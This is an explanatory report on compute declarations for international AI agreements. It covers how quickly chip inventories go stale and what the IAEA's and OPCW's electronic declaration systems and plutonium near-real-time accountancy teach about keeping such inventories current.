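# Electronic and near-real-time declaration systems for keeping compute inventories current

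## What is a compute declaration, and how fast does it go out of date?

A compute declaration is a government's formal statement of the computing power ("compute") for artificial intelligence on its territory. It lists the specialised chips by type, number, location and owner. Several proposals for international agreements on AI begin with such declarations, because a state that promised to limit or monitor AI development would have to show other states what equipment it held. The equipment changes quickly, so a declaration that was accurate in January can be badly wrong by December. Researchers have therefore looked at faster methods, such as electronic portals, registries of individual chips, and meters inside data centers that send readings automatically.

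### Chips, data centers and why agreements start there

These chips are accelerators, processors that do the vast amounts of simple arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own type, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Huawei sells a Chinese line, Ascend. Companies house accelerators by the thousand in data centers, which supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between the chips. According to *AI data centers*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, which works from public data, the largest sites use as much power as a small city and go from empty land to operation in under two years.

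A compute inventory records the number of accelerators by type, location and owner, and the data centers that house them. Type matters because one chip may do several times the work of another. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match its peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts cumulative world capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, an estimate based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and the press. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while the computing power in those shipments doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents. A declaration that gave chip numbers but not types would have understated this growth.

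AI development depends on data, algorithms and compute, and only compute is a physical thing that somebody can count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who do not speak for the UN, makes the case for starting with compute. Advanced AI needs huge amounts of it, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are easier to detect than data or code. A government can also withhold chips more easily than algorithms, which anyone with a copy can pass on. Compute is also measurable, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes an international body that would track the global flow of chips much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors fissile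 material.

The comparison has limits. A count of chips doesn't show what their owners run on them, and the UN board's scientists concede that a developer could avoid checks based on hardware location by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. The chips also belong mostly to companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government that declared its compute would largely be passing on reports from firms, some of them foreign.

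### What makes a declaration good

Inspectors check whether a declaration is correct, meaning everything in it is true, and complete, meaning nothing declarable is missing. If a state has three data centers and lists only two, with accurate chip counts, its declaration is correct but incomplete. If it lists all three but describes a hall of new accelerators as a hall of old ones, the list of sites is complete but the entry for that hall is incorrect. Incorrect entries are usually easier to find than omissions, because inspectors know which building to visit, while finding omissions requires a search for things missing from the declaration.

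In state attestation, a government vouches for a declaration and becomes answerable if the declaration is false. A data center operator's spreadsheet may be accurate and still carry no attestation.

Staleness is the gap between the last declared inventory and the real one at a given moment. It can arise without dishonesty, because a declaration that was correct and complete when signed becomes incomplete as soon as more accelerators arrive. It also makes dishonesty harder to detect. An inspector who finds 200,000 unlisted accelerators eleven months after the last declaration cannot tell from it whether the state bought them since then or had already hidden them when it signed.

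### Four jobs

When an operator installs 50,000 accelerators in a new hall, someone has to measure what is there, by scanning serial numbers or metering the hall's power draw. The result has to reach the inspectorate, the body that receives and checks the data, by post, web portal or automatic feed. The government of the host state, where the hall stands, has to vouch for the figure. The inspectorate then has to check it against other evidence, such as satellite images, a manufacturer's sales records or a site visit.

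Any system for keeping inventories current has to measure compute, transmit the figures, vouch for them and check them, and a new technology usually improves only one or two of these steps. A web portal speeds up transmission, a power meter helps with measurement, and satellite images help with checking. By September 2026, Epoch AI had used satellite images and building permits to cover 86 sites, which held only an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

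Reporting more often does not make the reports more accurate. If the operator keeps the new hall out of its records, a daily upload will omit its 50,000 accelerators just as an annual return would. Frequent data does give a checker more to compare, since false figures have to agree with electricity use and deliveries week after week, but somebody still has to make the comparison. The UN board's scientists write that self-reporting does not remove the need for external oversight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that large compute providers report the location of their data centers to domestic regulators, with inspections to ensure that the reports are accurate.

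### Four rhythms

What speed does change is staleness, and there the choice of rhythm matters.

Under periodic reporting, the state sends a full return every year, quarter or month. Officials can read the whole document before they sign it, but the inspectorate receives no updates between returns.

In event-driven reporting, a change to the inventory, such as a purchase, a transfer or the opening of a hall, triggers a notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines a baseline inventory with event notices. Each party would locate and inventory its covered clusters of AI chips within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and consolidate them in declared facilities. After that it would give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips, domestic or international, and would destroy none without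 oversight. An inspectorate would thus learn of a move before it happened, which periodic returns cannot offer. The weakness of event-driven reporting is that the absence of a notice can mean either that nothing has changed or that somebody has failed to report a change, and an outside observer cannot tell which.

Near-real-time reporting means sending batches of records every few days or weeks. The term comes from nuclear accountancy, where it refers to balancing the material in a plant that often instead of about once a year.

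Under continuous reporting, data center equipment sends the inspectorate a feed of telemetry, meaning measurements it records about itself, so nobody has to compile a batch. The newest reading may be seconds old, but the feed covers only rooms that have instruments, so it can be current and still incomplete.

### The arithmetic of staleness

If an inventory grows steadily by a factor of *g* each year, a declaration that is *t* years old misses a share of the real stock equal to 1 − 1/*g*^*t*. A state that declared 1 million H100 equivalents on 1 January and grew its stock 2.5 times over the year would hold 2.5 million by 31 December, so its declaration would miss 60% of the real stock.

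The factor of 2.5 comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled public data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. It found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, growing about 2.5 times a year. The number of chips in a leading system and the performance per chip each grew 1.6 times a year, which together account for this growth. The table applies the formula to the growth in chip numbers alone, to the growth in performance, and to the threefold growth that Epoch AI estimates for the world's stock of AI compute in 2025.

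| Time since the last return | Missing at 1.6× a year | Missing at 2.5× a year | Missing at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 38% | 60% | 67% |
| One quarter | 11% | 20% | 24% |
| One month | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| One week | 0.9% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| One day | 0.13% | 0.25% | 0.30% |

These figures are for the worst case, just before the next return is due. If compute grows 2.5 times a year, an annual return misses about 35% of it on average over the year. At that growth rate, moving from annual to monthly returns reduces the worst-case gap by 53 percentage points, and moving from monthly to daily reduces it by another seven.

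How well the 2.5 figure fits a national inventory is less certain. The supercomputer dataset captures an estimated 10–20% of existing capacity, and leading machines may grow at a different pace from everything else a country owns. Newer figures are close to it, though: Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly additions of computing capacity had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. This is the growth of additions, not of the total stock, but if additions keep growing at a constant rate, the stock's growth rate will approach the same value. The 60% figure can be exceeded, as the threefold growth of 2025 shows, and it would be far too high for a country that buys few chips.

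Processing time adds to the delay. If officials take 60 days to compile and examine an annual return, the inspectorate's latest usable record can be 14 months old, and the missing share rises from 60% to about 66%. The effect is proportionally larger for more frequent reporting. A daily feed whose readings wait 30 days for an analyst misses up to 7.5%, which is no better than a monthly return read immediately.

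The formula also assumes smooth growth, but real inventories grow in jumps. According to Epoch AI, the Colossus 1 data center, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 by 17 February 2025. A declaration dated 31 December could have understated that site's compute by half within seven weeks. In a country with only one or two large sites, opening a single hall could make the national total equally wrong. The formula doesn't account for chips that move, either. A state could sell 50,000 accelerators abroad and buy 50,000 others, leaving its total unchanged but its list of locations wrong. Reporting individual events handles jumps and transfers better than declaring totals more often.

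### Does any state have to declare its compute to another?

As of early December 2026, no published agreement seems to oblige one state to tell another, or an international body, how many accelerators it has or where its data centers are. Domestic reporting rules, where they exist, require companies to report to their own governments. The closest cross-border equivalent is in the commercial chip deals that the United States made with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, which put reporting requirements on a select group of end users, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. Those requirements apply only to particular buyers, and neither side declares a national inventory under them.

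The United States and China came closest to discussing compute declarations in the autumn of 2026, but they did not do so publicly. After President Trump received President Xi in Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government's text, as reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions chips or data centers. The incident channel was still not operational by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI,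 but no written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Even a modest incident channel would need some of the groundwork that a compute declaration requires. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in the same article that September's limited results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could accommodate.

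Agreements among friendlier states do not fill the gap either. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that in November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains, under which they would share information on where those chains need to diversify. Published accounts of the declaration mention no exchange of inventories.

States have accepted such duties for weapons. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic nuclear arms, included a classified agreement on exchanging the coordinates of declared arms, which the draft superintelligence treaty cites as a precedent for locating chips. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in December 2026 and hopes to conclude an AI safety "pact" at the group's Manchester summit in November 2027. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that few people know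 what form the pact will take.

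## What changed when the IAEA moved nuclear declarations from paper to a web portal?

No state has to declare its compute to another, but most states already declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. At the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a yearly report by the IAEA's Director General. Under these agreements, a state reports the nuclear material it holds, and the IAEA verifies the report to confirm that the material stays in peaceful use. Of those states, 144 also had an Additional Protocol in force, which extends reporting to related activities such as uranium mining, the manufacture and export of specialised equipment, and research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material.

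In May 2017 the IAEA opened the State Declarations Portal, a website where governments can send their nuclear declarations and receive replies. The portal made declarations easier to send and gave both sides a common record of their exchanges. It did not change reporting deadlines, who counts the material, or the government's responsibility for the figures.

### Microfilm, fax and email

In the IAEA's early years, most states sent their reports by post or delivered them by hand. *How the State Declarations Portal Provides A Secure Communication Channel* (Murray, Mock and colleagues, 2021), a paper by IAEA staff, dates the first report on a transfer of sampled nuclear material to 1959 and the first Additional Protocol declaration to March 1998. Both came by post. Over the years, states also sent data on microfilm, cassettes, removable disks, CD-ROMs and USB sticks, as well as by fax and, increasingly,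 email.

Having so many channels slowed communication. Officials could not easily tell which channel would reach the right person or which was fastest, and a report might pass through several people on its way. Email removed some of those steps, but officials had to remember which of many addresses to use for each kind of information. When someone left and the office closed their inbox, it was hard to keep the record of past exchanges. Email also carried security risks. The IAEA had a large volume of messages to handle, registering 23,682 official communications from member states in 2020 alone.

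Paper declarations also made work for IAEA staff in Vienna. *Additional Protocol (AP) Protocol Reporter Version 3.0 (PR3) System Design Specification (SDS)* (Braden, Cain and colleagues, 2015) allowed for staff to enter the declarations into a database themselves. Alain Rialhe, who headed the IAEA section that analyses declarations, called the process "quite lengthy and labour intensive" in an article published a month before the portal's launch (IAEA, 2017). After processing a declaration, his section sent comments to the state, which could lead to several more exchanges. *21st Century Declarations* (Queirolo, Rialhe and colleagues, 2014) had already reported that the volume of declarations had grown and that submission methods had kept up with neither the volume nor the available technology. Maps, which certain Additional Protocol declarations include for each nuclear site, were also a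 difficulty, and *Digital Declarations* (2014) describes IAEA trials of receiving them in digital form.

### One declaration through Protocol Reporter

The IAEA tried to improve how states prepared declarations before it changed how they sent them. Protocol Reporter is a free Windows program for compiling Additional Protocol declarations. *Protocol Reporter Update* (Rialhe, Therios and Idinger, 2014) dates version 1.0 to 1999 and version 2.0 to December 2008. Version 3.0 followed in 2016, after joint work with the US Department of Energy. The design documents for version 3.0 show how its designers planned for a declaration to move through the program.

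Suppose a university laboratory studies uranium enrichment without using any uranium. A researcher there, called a "contributor" in the program, creates an entry describing the work and its location. Some answers come from fixed lists that the IAEA supplies. For example, the state cannot edit the list of fuel-cycle stages, which contains only the kinds of research it has to declare. The researcher can attach files and add internal comments, which appear in a different colour because they stay inside the country. The laboratory then sends the entry to the state authority, the national office responsible for safeguards, by email, shared drive or whatever method the state prefers.

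The state authority collects entries from laboratories, mines and factories, groups them into one declaration for each relevant article of the protocol, and combines the declarations into a submission. Protocol Reporter uses "declaration" more narrowly than diplomats do, who mean the whole submission that the government vouches for. *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol* (Kovacic, Cain and colleagues, 2017) reports that the released version kept this division of labour. Contributors need to know their own sites, and only the state authority needs to know the protocol in detail.

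The program checks a submission for missing or invalid information before export. Cain, Kovacic and colleagues (2014), in *Additional Protocol (AP) Protocol Reporter Version 3.0 (PR3) System Requirements Specification (SRS)*, specified that errors should produce warnings without stopping the export, so a government can knowingly send an incomplete file. They also required a valid declaration to contain at least one entry or an explicit "No Change" or "Nothing to Declare". This follows from the reporting rules, under which a state with no relevant exports in a quarter still files a null declaration, as a US Department of Energy fact sheet (2021) shows. In event-driven reporting, a missing notice could mean that nothing happened or that the state failed to report. The rule removes much of this ambiguity because a null declaration commits the state to saying that nothing happened.

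On export, the program writes a file with only the declarable data and locks the submission against further editing. The state then sends the file by courier, email, disk or flash drive, or prints it. Cain and colleagues note that the program cannot track this step, that the IAEA would need another way to tell the state whether it could read the file, and that the state is responsible for following up. They list direct electronic transmission as a possible additional feature.

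### Why the desktop program aged badly

Protocol Reporter depended on the operating system of the computer it ran on. By 2014, Rialhe and colleagues reported, version 2.0 had compatibility problems with newer 64-bit systems. Its replacement came out in 2016, almost eight years after version 2.0. Because many states use the program mainly once a year, they could easily discover a fault like this just before a deadline.

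Each installation was also separate from the others. Version 3.0 is designed without a central server or user accounts, so the IAEA has to send out files whenever it changes a list of permitted answers. The protocols vary, and the designers planned separate data templates for China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom. Each entry was to carry a log of who changed it and when, but Braden and colleagues acknowledged that the log would split if two people edited separate copies. The program would also take the name in the log from a setting that the user had typed in.

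Reusing old data was another burden. Version 3.0 splits some fields from earlier versions into several smaller ones, so an old submission is incomplete when imported, and someone has to copy text into the new fields by hand before the state can reuse it. A compute registry would face this problem more often, because new accelerator types appear every year and fields designed for one generation may not suit the next.

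A website avoids most of these faults, because the IAEA can update it once for everybody. However, state authorities can still request the Protocol Reporter software through the portal or by email, according to the IAEA's *Forms and Templates*. A state can prepare its declaration on the desktop and send it through the web.

### How the portal works

Officials log in to the portal with a personal PIN and a code from a small hardware token, which generates a new one every 60 seconds, so a thief would need both the PIN and the token.

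Before uploading a file, the official encrypts it with the IAEA's public key, which anyone may use to lock a file but which cannot unlock it. Only the matching private key, which the IAEA holds, can do that. The file stays encrypted as it crosses the internet, the public-facing website and the IAEA's internal network, and staff decrypt it only inside the separate safeguards network. The portal is an attractive target because it collects many states' nuclear reports. It refuses unencrypted files, which also spares officials from deciding which files are sensitive enough to encrypt, a decision they could get wrong.

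The official also signs the file with their own private key. The IAEA checks this digital signature after decrypting the file, which gives it good reason to believe that the file came from that user and that nobody altered it on the way. The signature also makes it hard for the sender to deny having sent the file, but it does not show whether the contents are true.

Because the portal keeps files encrypted until they reach the safeguards network, the website cannot check their contents during upload. It therefore cannot offer the feature Cain and colleagues had imagined, which would immediately show a state whether the IAEA could read and validate its file. That check has to wait until the file is inside the network. A compute portal would face the same choice between instant error messages and a public-facing server that cannot read the files it receives.

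The IAEA also replies through the portal. Its replies include acknowledgement letters, requests for information and summaries of the reports it has received. It signs them with its own key and encrypts them for one, some or all of a state's registered users. Users can attach informal comments to an exchange and search earlier exchanges, so a new official does not have to reconstruct past correspondence from a predecessor's inbox.

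Operators of nuclear facilities can also take part, each in a separate compartment. Murray and colleagues mention this only briefly, but a compute portal would need it, because rival cloud companies would file through the same government and would not want each other to see their chip counts.

The portal accepts almost any type of file. By 2025 states were using it for nuclear material accounts, Additional Protocol declarations and facility design questionnaires. In 2024 the IAEA added categories that let a state reply to a particular IAEA message by subject.

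### Who uses it

By the end of June 2025, eight years after the launch, 127 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had joined the portal, along with the European Commission and ABACC, the joint Brazilian and Argentine agency that accounts for the two countries' nuclear material. Murray and colleagues counted 94 states using the portal by mid-2021, so growth slowed from about 94 states in the first four years to about 33 in the next four.

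Joining the portal is voluntary, and a state that joins can still use other channels. The IAEA's *State Declarations Portal (SDP)* page requires new users to open an IAEA account and then apply by email, and the IAEA's *State Declarations Portal* course for officials takes four to eight hours. This is a small burden for a large nuclear regulator, but a ministry that files one short return a year may find it more trouble than sending a letter.

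The absence of 64 states from the portal may leave only a small gap in its coverage. Ninety-nine states have small quantities protocols, which reduce the reporting duties of countries with little or no nuclear material, and a regional body may send some reports for its members. If most of the absent states are in these groups, the portal already covers nearly all the significant material. Membership alone can't confirm this, because a state may join the portal but send little through it.

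Early use of the portal was modest. The IAEA had received 3,551 submissions through it by mid-2021. Even if all of them had arrived in 2020, they would have made up only 15% of the official communications the IAEA registered that year. The comparison is rough, since one submission can hold several files. The IAEA says use has grown steadily since then, but some declarations still arrive on paper. Its 2025 report describes new document-processing software that reduces the typing these require.

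### What became faster, and what stayed the same

The portal delivers files straight to the safeguards department, with no post and few people in between. This was especially useful during the Covid-19 lockdowns, when post was unreliable and many officials worked from home. Structured files also save the IAEA from retyping figures, but states can still upload scanned letters, which somebody has to read. Murray and colleagues don't compare processing times or errors before and after the launch, so the size of the gains in speed and accuracy is unclear. The evidence for better dialogue is a little firmer. By mid-2021 the IAEA had sent states 678 reports through the portal, about one for every five submissions it received.

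The move to a web portal did not change the deadlines. A state's first Additional Protocol declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, 60 days more than the draft superintelligence treaty would allow for an inventory of AI chips. Each later update covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 May. Reports on exports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter. Electronic delivery can save days, but the schedule still runs to months. If a compute agreement copied the annual rule and a country's stock of compute grew 2.5-fold each year, a declaration describing the stock on 31 December would miss 29% of the real total on 15 May, and 71% on the day before the next one was due.

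The state must still find out what to declare, which Kovacic and colleagues call one of the most daunting parts of the job. A government may have good records of the fuel in its research reactor but know nothing of a private company that makes parts for nuclear facilities. The US laboratories that train other governments teach them to search company websites, trade publications and research journals, and then to work through a series of yes-or-no questions about each activity they find. They also advise recording why an activity was not declarable, in case somebody asks later. A government compiling a compute inventory would need to do a similar search for private owners of data centers, because a portal receives only what the government has found.

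The government still has to approve a submission before sending it, and it is responsible under the safeguards agreement whichever channel it uses. According to the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2021, the agency checks that declarations are correct and complete. It compares them with inspection results, satellite images, trade information and readings from instruments at nuclear sites, some of which are sent remotely.

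A better system for submitting declarations does not help when a state stops submitting them. On 29 January 2026, the IAEA (2026) wrote to Iran that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use unless Iran provided declarations, reports on its affected nuclear facilities, and access to verify them. Iran replied four days later that "acts of aggression" and continuing threats had made it impossible to implement safeguards normally.

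## Why do many states still not send chemical weapons declarations electronically?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, opened an encrypted channel for government declarations in July 2014, almost three years before the IAEA opened its portal. By 21 April 2026, 69 of the 193 states in the Chemical Weapons Convention had registered for it, a much smaller share than the IAEA's 127 of 191. This is partly because nearly half of the Convention's members file no annual declaration. But about half of those that do file still use other routes, mostly by having a diplomat hand over paper or a disc. The OPCW publishes good figures on how many states use these other routes, but much less on why.

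### From the factory to The Hague

The Convention bans chemical weapons and requires monitoring of civilian chemicals that somebody could turn into them. It lists chemicals in three schedules, from Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents, to Schedule 3, which includes chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. A company that makes, uses or trades declarable amounts reports to its country's National Authority, the government office responsible for the Convention, which combines the companies' reports and sends a declaration to the OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat. Factories that make ordinary organic chemicals outside the schedules are also declarable. According to OPCW (2025), the organisation's report on 2024, they made up 4,617 of the 5,502 declarable facilities, which were spread over 80 states.

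The main return covers the previous calendar year and is due by 31 March. States with plants that handle scheduled chemicals also send forecasts each autumn for the year ahead. For 2024, 101 states eventually filed the main return, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Eleven of them filed only to say they had nothing to declare.

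Those eleven did so voluntarily. Unlike the IAEA's Additional Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention does not require null declarations in the annual return, so when a return is missing, the Secretariat has to ask why. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) shows that in 2024 the Secretariat contacted eight states that had declared activities for 2022 but sent nothing for 2023.

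### One total for the whole country

Each declaration describes individual plants and also gives a single national total for each chemical, called aggregate national data. If three firms import 200, 300 and 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, the National Authority declares imports of 1,000 tonnes. It can also report that an amount fell below the declaration threshold without giving the figure. Because the total doesn't show what each firm did, aggregation helps protect privacy as well as shortening the declaration.

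A country can have aggregate data even if it has no chemical plants. For 2024, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka declared only their national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals.

The Secretariat can also check trade totals by comparing the exporting government's figure with the importing government's. The two often disagree. The declarations for 2023 showed 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold, and 567 of these (70%), involving 89 states, had discrepancies. A mismatch is weak evidence of cheating, since a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can cause one. An inspectorate could compare exports and imports of accelerators in the same way, but the chemical record suggests that it would spend much of its time on differences in bookkeeping.

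### Software for preparing the declaration

In November 2008 the Secretariat released the Electronic Declarations Tool for National Authorities (EDNA). According to the OPCW, version 1.0 covered only aggregate national data and plants making chemicals outside the schedules. Officials entered the figures or edited an earlier file, and could choose chemicals from a built-in database. EDNA could print the standard paper forms or write an electronic file that the Secretariat could load into its database. An authorised representative of the state delivered that file on a CD-ROM.

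The OPCW's *EDNA User Guide* describes version 2.5, which also handled Schedule 2 and 3 plants, calculated national totals automatically and warned of errors before submission. Like the IAEA's Protocol Reporter, the program was a Windows program for a single workstation.

The Electronic Declaration Information System (EDIS) replaced EDNA in February 2020. It kept EDNA's functions and let several users work on a declaration from different places. It also covered tear gas and other riot control agents, and a second version in September 2021 added old chemical weapons, such as shells left from the world wars.

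### The diplomatic pouch and SIX

Many declarations contain classified information, so states could not just email them, whether as EDNA files or paper forms. Until 2014 the only authorised way to send such documents was to deliver them in person. A National Authority usually sent its declaration by diplomatic pouch to its country's representatives in The Hague, and one of them carried it to the Secretariat. States that missed the deadline had to fill in a questionnaire, and "logistical difficulties" in transmission were among the most common reasons they gave, according to the OPCW's *Secure Information Exchange (SIX)* (2014). Some governments broke the rules by sending confidential material by post or ordinary email.

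The Secure Information Exchange system (SIX), which opened in July 2014, lets states upload their declarations. An official encrypts and signs the file, sends it through the SIX website and receives an automatic message when the Secretariat downloads it. Once staff have decrypted the file, they confirm this by email and copy in the state's permanent representative. The Secretariat doesn't normally need a signed paper original as well. Under the terms in the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025), each government can have four users, up from two at the launch, and can provide the signature on a scanned letter.

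States can send any type of file through SIX, including a scan of a paper form. They can also deliver a well-structured EDNA file by hand on a disc. Filing in electronic format is therefore different from sending electronically, and the Secretariat counts the two separately.

### How many states use each tool

The Secretariat's counts of electronic formats come from the OPCW's *Status Report on the Verification Information System* (2019) and its 2020, 2021 and 2022 editions. Each row covers declarations that states filed that year about the previous year. The figures for other tools in 2019 and 2020 are the total minus EDNA and EDIS.

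| Year of filing | States filing in electronic format | EDNA | EDIS | Other tools | Registered for SIX at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | at least 56 | 56 | – | not given | 56 |
| 2019 | 53 | 48 | – | 5 | 59 |
| 2020 | 48 | 38 | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| 2021 | 54 | 29 | 20 | 5 | 61 |
| 2022 | 53 | 24 | 24 | 5 | not given |

Many EDNA users switched to EDIS, but few governments that had worked on paper did, so the total number of states filing electronically hardly changed. The dip in 2020 coincided with both the release of EDIS and the start of the pandemic, and their effects cannot be separated using these figures. The 2022 count appears to be the latest that the OPCW has published by tool. In later years, between 83 and 90 states had something to declare. If the number was similar in 2022, roughly six in ten of them filed electronically.

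In 2024, 41 of the 102 states that filed declarations for 2023 sent them through the OPCW's Secure Information Exchange (SIX) system. The next *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) shows that 43 of 93 filers had used SIX by 31 May 2025. The OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026) reports that 42 of the 72 declarations received by 21 April 2026, or 58.3%, had come through SIX.

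That last percentage is probably too high. Its denominator, 72, is also the number of states that had filed by the deadline three weeks earlier, and in 2025 eleven more filed during the same three weeks. If a similar number did so in 2026, the share was close to half. The previous year's update has the same problem. It counts 77 declarations by 30 April 2025, but the Secretariat's dated list contains 88, which would lower the SIX share from 51.9% to 45%. The number of states that send their annual declaration through SIX has stayed between 40 and 43 since 2024, and much of the apparent growth in the share comes from the changing denominator.

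### Documents that come back

The Secretariat also sends documents to governments through SIX. In 2025 it used SIX to send 44 states notes about discrepancies in their trade figures, 35 states redacted copies of states' declarations, and two states its detailed annual report on verification. The Secretariat distributes the redacted declarations twice a year so that governments receive some of what the others have declared.

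A government therefore has a reason to register even if it prefers to deliver its declaration by hand. This may partly explain why 69 states had registered but only 42 had filed through SIX by April 2026, though other states may have been late or had nothing to declare.

A government that relies on the pouch can't assume that its data will never cross the internet, which weakens one possible reason for not using SIX. Since May 2025 the Secretariat has been able to send registered users classified documents through SIX with information about any member state, including states that don't use the system.

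### What holds states back

The best-documented reason is that SIX is optional. A registered state can go back to hand delivery whenever it likes, and the Convention's deadlines are the same for both routes.

There is also good evidence that limited capacity is one reason. The Secretariat gives individual help to states that struggle to identify declarable activities, collect the data and prepare a declaration, and software does little to solve those problems. To use SIX, officials must also maintain cryptographic keys and working accounts. The Secretariat reported in 2022 that faults peaked around the filing deadlines, mostly because of problems with accounts. In-person help seems to work. In 2018 staff visited six National Authorities to set up SIX, and registrations rose from 46 states to 56, an increase that the Secretariat credited particularly to its assistance. During 2020 and 2021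 it offered virtual meetings, and the total grew by one state a year. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the states that found it easiest to join may already have done so.

National security rules are a plausible obstacle, though the evidence is thinner. EDNA's guide warns that installation needs administrator rights and may fail on computers in a "security controlled environment", a description that fits many offices that handle classified files. When SIX opened, each government could set the highest classification level it would accept through the system, and the Secretariat expected some to accept only unclassified documents. So the OPCW foresaw the problem, but this evidence doesn't identify any state that avoided the systems because of it.

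There is clearer evidence of habit. Two years after EDIS superseded EDNA, as many states still used EDNA as EDIS. In 2024 the Secretariat dropped a planned release of EDIS, partly because of "insufficient demand among States Parties for new features". For a ministry that sends one short table a year, a new system may take more effort than it saves. Governments sent 2,588 documents through SIX in almost twelve years, about a ninth as many as the official communications that the IAEA registered in 2020 alone. More frequent contact is probably one reason why the IAEA's portal attracted more states, although neither organisation has tested this.

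It is even harder to establish that distrust of the channel keeps states from using it. Registrations for SIX kept rising after 2018, when Dutch authorities caught Russian intelligence officers preparing to break into the OPCW's network. That is some evidence against a general loss of confidence, but it doesn't show whether distrust deterred the states that never registered. The OPCW does not seem to have published a survey of those states.

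The Secretariat has had trouble with its own software too. In 2020 it began to replace the system that stores industry declarations, which it expected to become "increasingly unstable". Staff changes stopped the project in 2021, and at the end of 2024 it was about 40% complete, with delivery planned for the end of 2026. A compute inspectorate that asked for frequent electronic declarations would need a dependable database to make much use of them.

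### Would sending them electronically make them timelier?

The main argument for SIX was that sending declarations by diplomatic pouch made them late. The number of states filing late did fall, but mostly before SIX could have had an effect. Thirty-nine states filed late for 2012 and 22 for 2013, and the 2013 deadline passed three months before SIX opened. The number reached a low of eight for 2018, jumped to 28 for 2019, when the deadline fell at the start of the pandemic, and was 20 for 2023. Half of those 20 states were more than 30 days late. Slow delivery could account for some of that, but difficulty in gathering the data is at least as likely.

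For an inventory of accelerators, the reporting schedule would matter more than the delivery time. If a country's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, a declaration of its stock on 31 December would miss 20% of the real total by the 31 March deadline. Two weeks in a diplomatic pouch would raise that to 23%. That delay would be serious only under an agreement that required monthly or weekly declarations, and such an agreement could hardly leave electronic filing optional.

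## What did near-real-time accounting of plutonium achieve, and where did it fall short?

Some plutonium plants already account for their stock monthly or more often, using a method called near-real-time accountancy (NRTA). Operators at several plants in Japan have reported this way to the IAEA since the 1990s, and the schedule at the largest plant calls for a new account about every ten days. The plant keeps running during NRTA, whereas for the ordinary yearly account the operator first stops it and clears out its equipment. NRTA made it possible to notice a large, sudden loss within weeks. It did much less to reveal slow losses, and at the largest plants it could not reliably detect the amount of plutonium that worries the IAEA.

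Plutonium is hard to account for mainly because plants handle it as a bulk material. A reprocessing plant chops up spent reactor fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates out the plutonium. Other plants mix plutonium powder with uranium to make new fuel, called mixed oxide (MOX). Plutonium in a tank or a powder line can't be counted as separate items, so the operator has to measure it.

### The balance and its error

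Accountants at these plants draw up a material balance for each period. They add receipts to the opening stock, then subtract shipments and the closing stock:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". If a plant starts the month with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 667 kg, ships 660 kg and ends with 304 kg, its MUF is 3 kg. Somebody may have taken the 3 kg, or it may be stuck inside a pipe or have left with the waste. It may also not exist, because every figure in the balance contains a measurement error. The standard error of the MUF is the typical size of their combined error.

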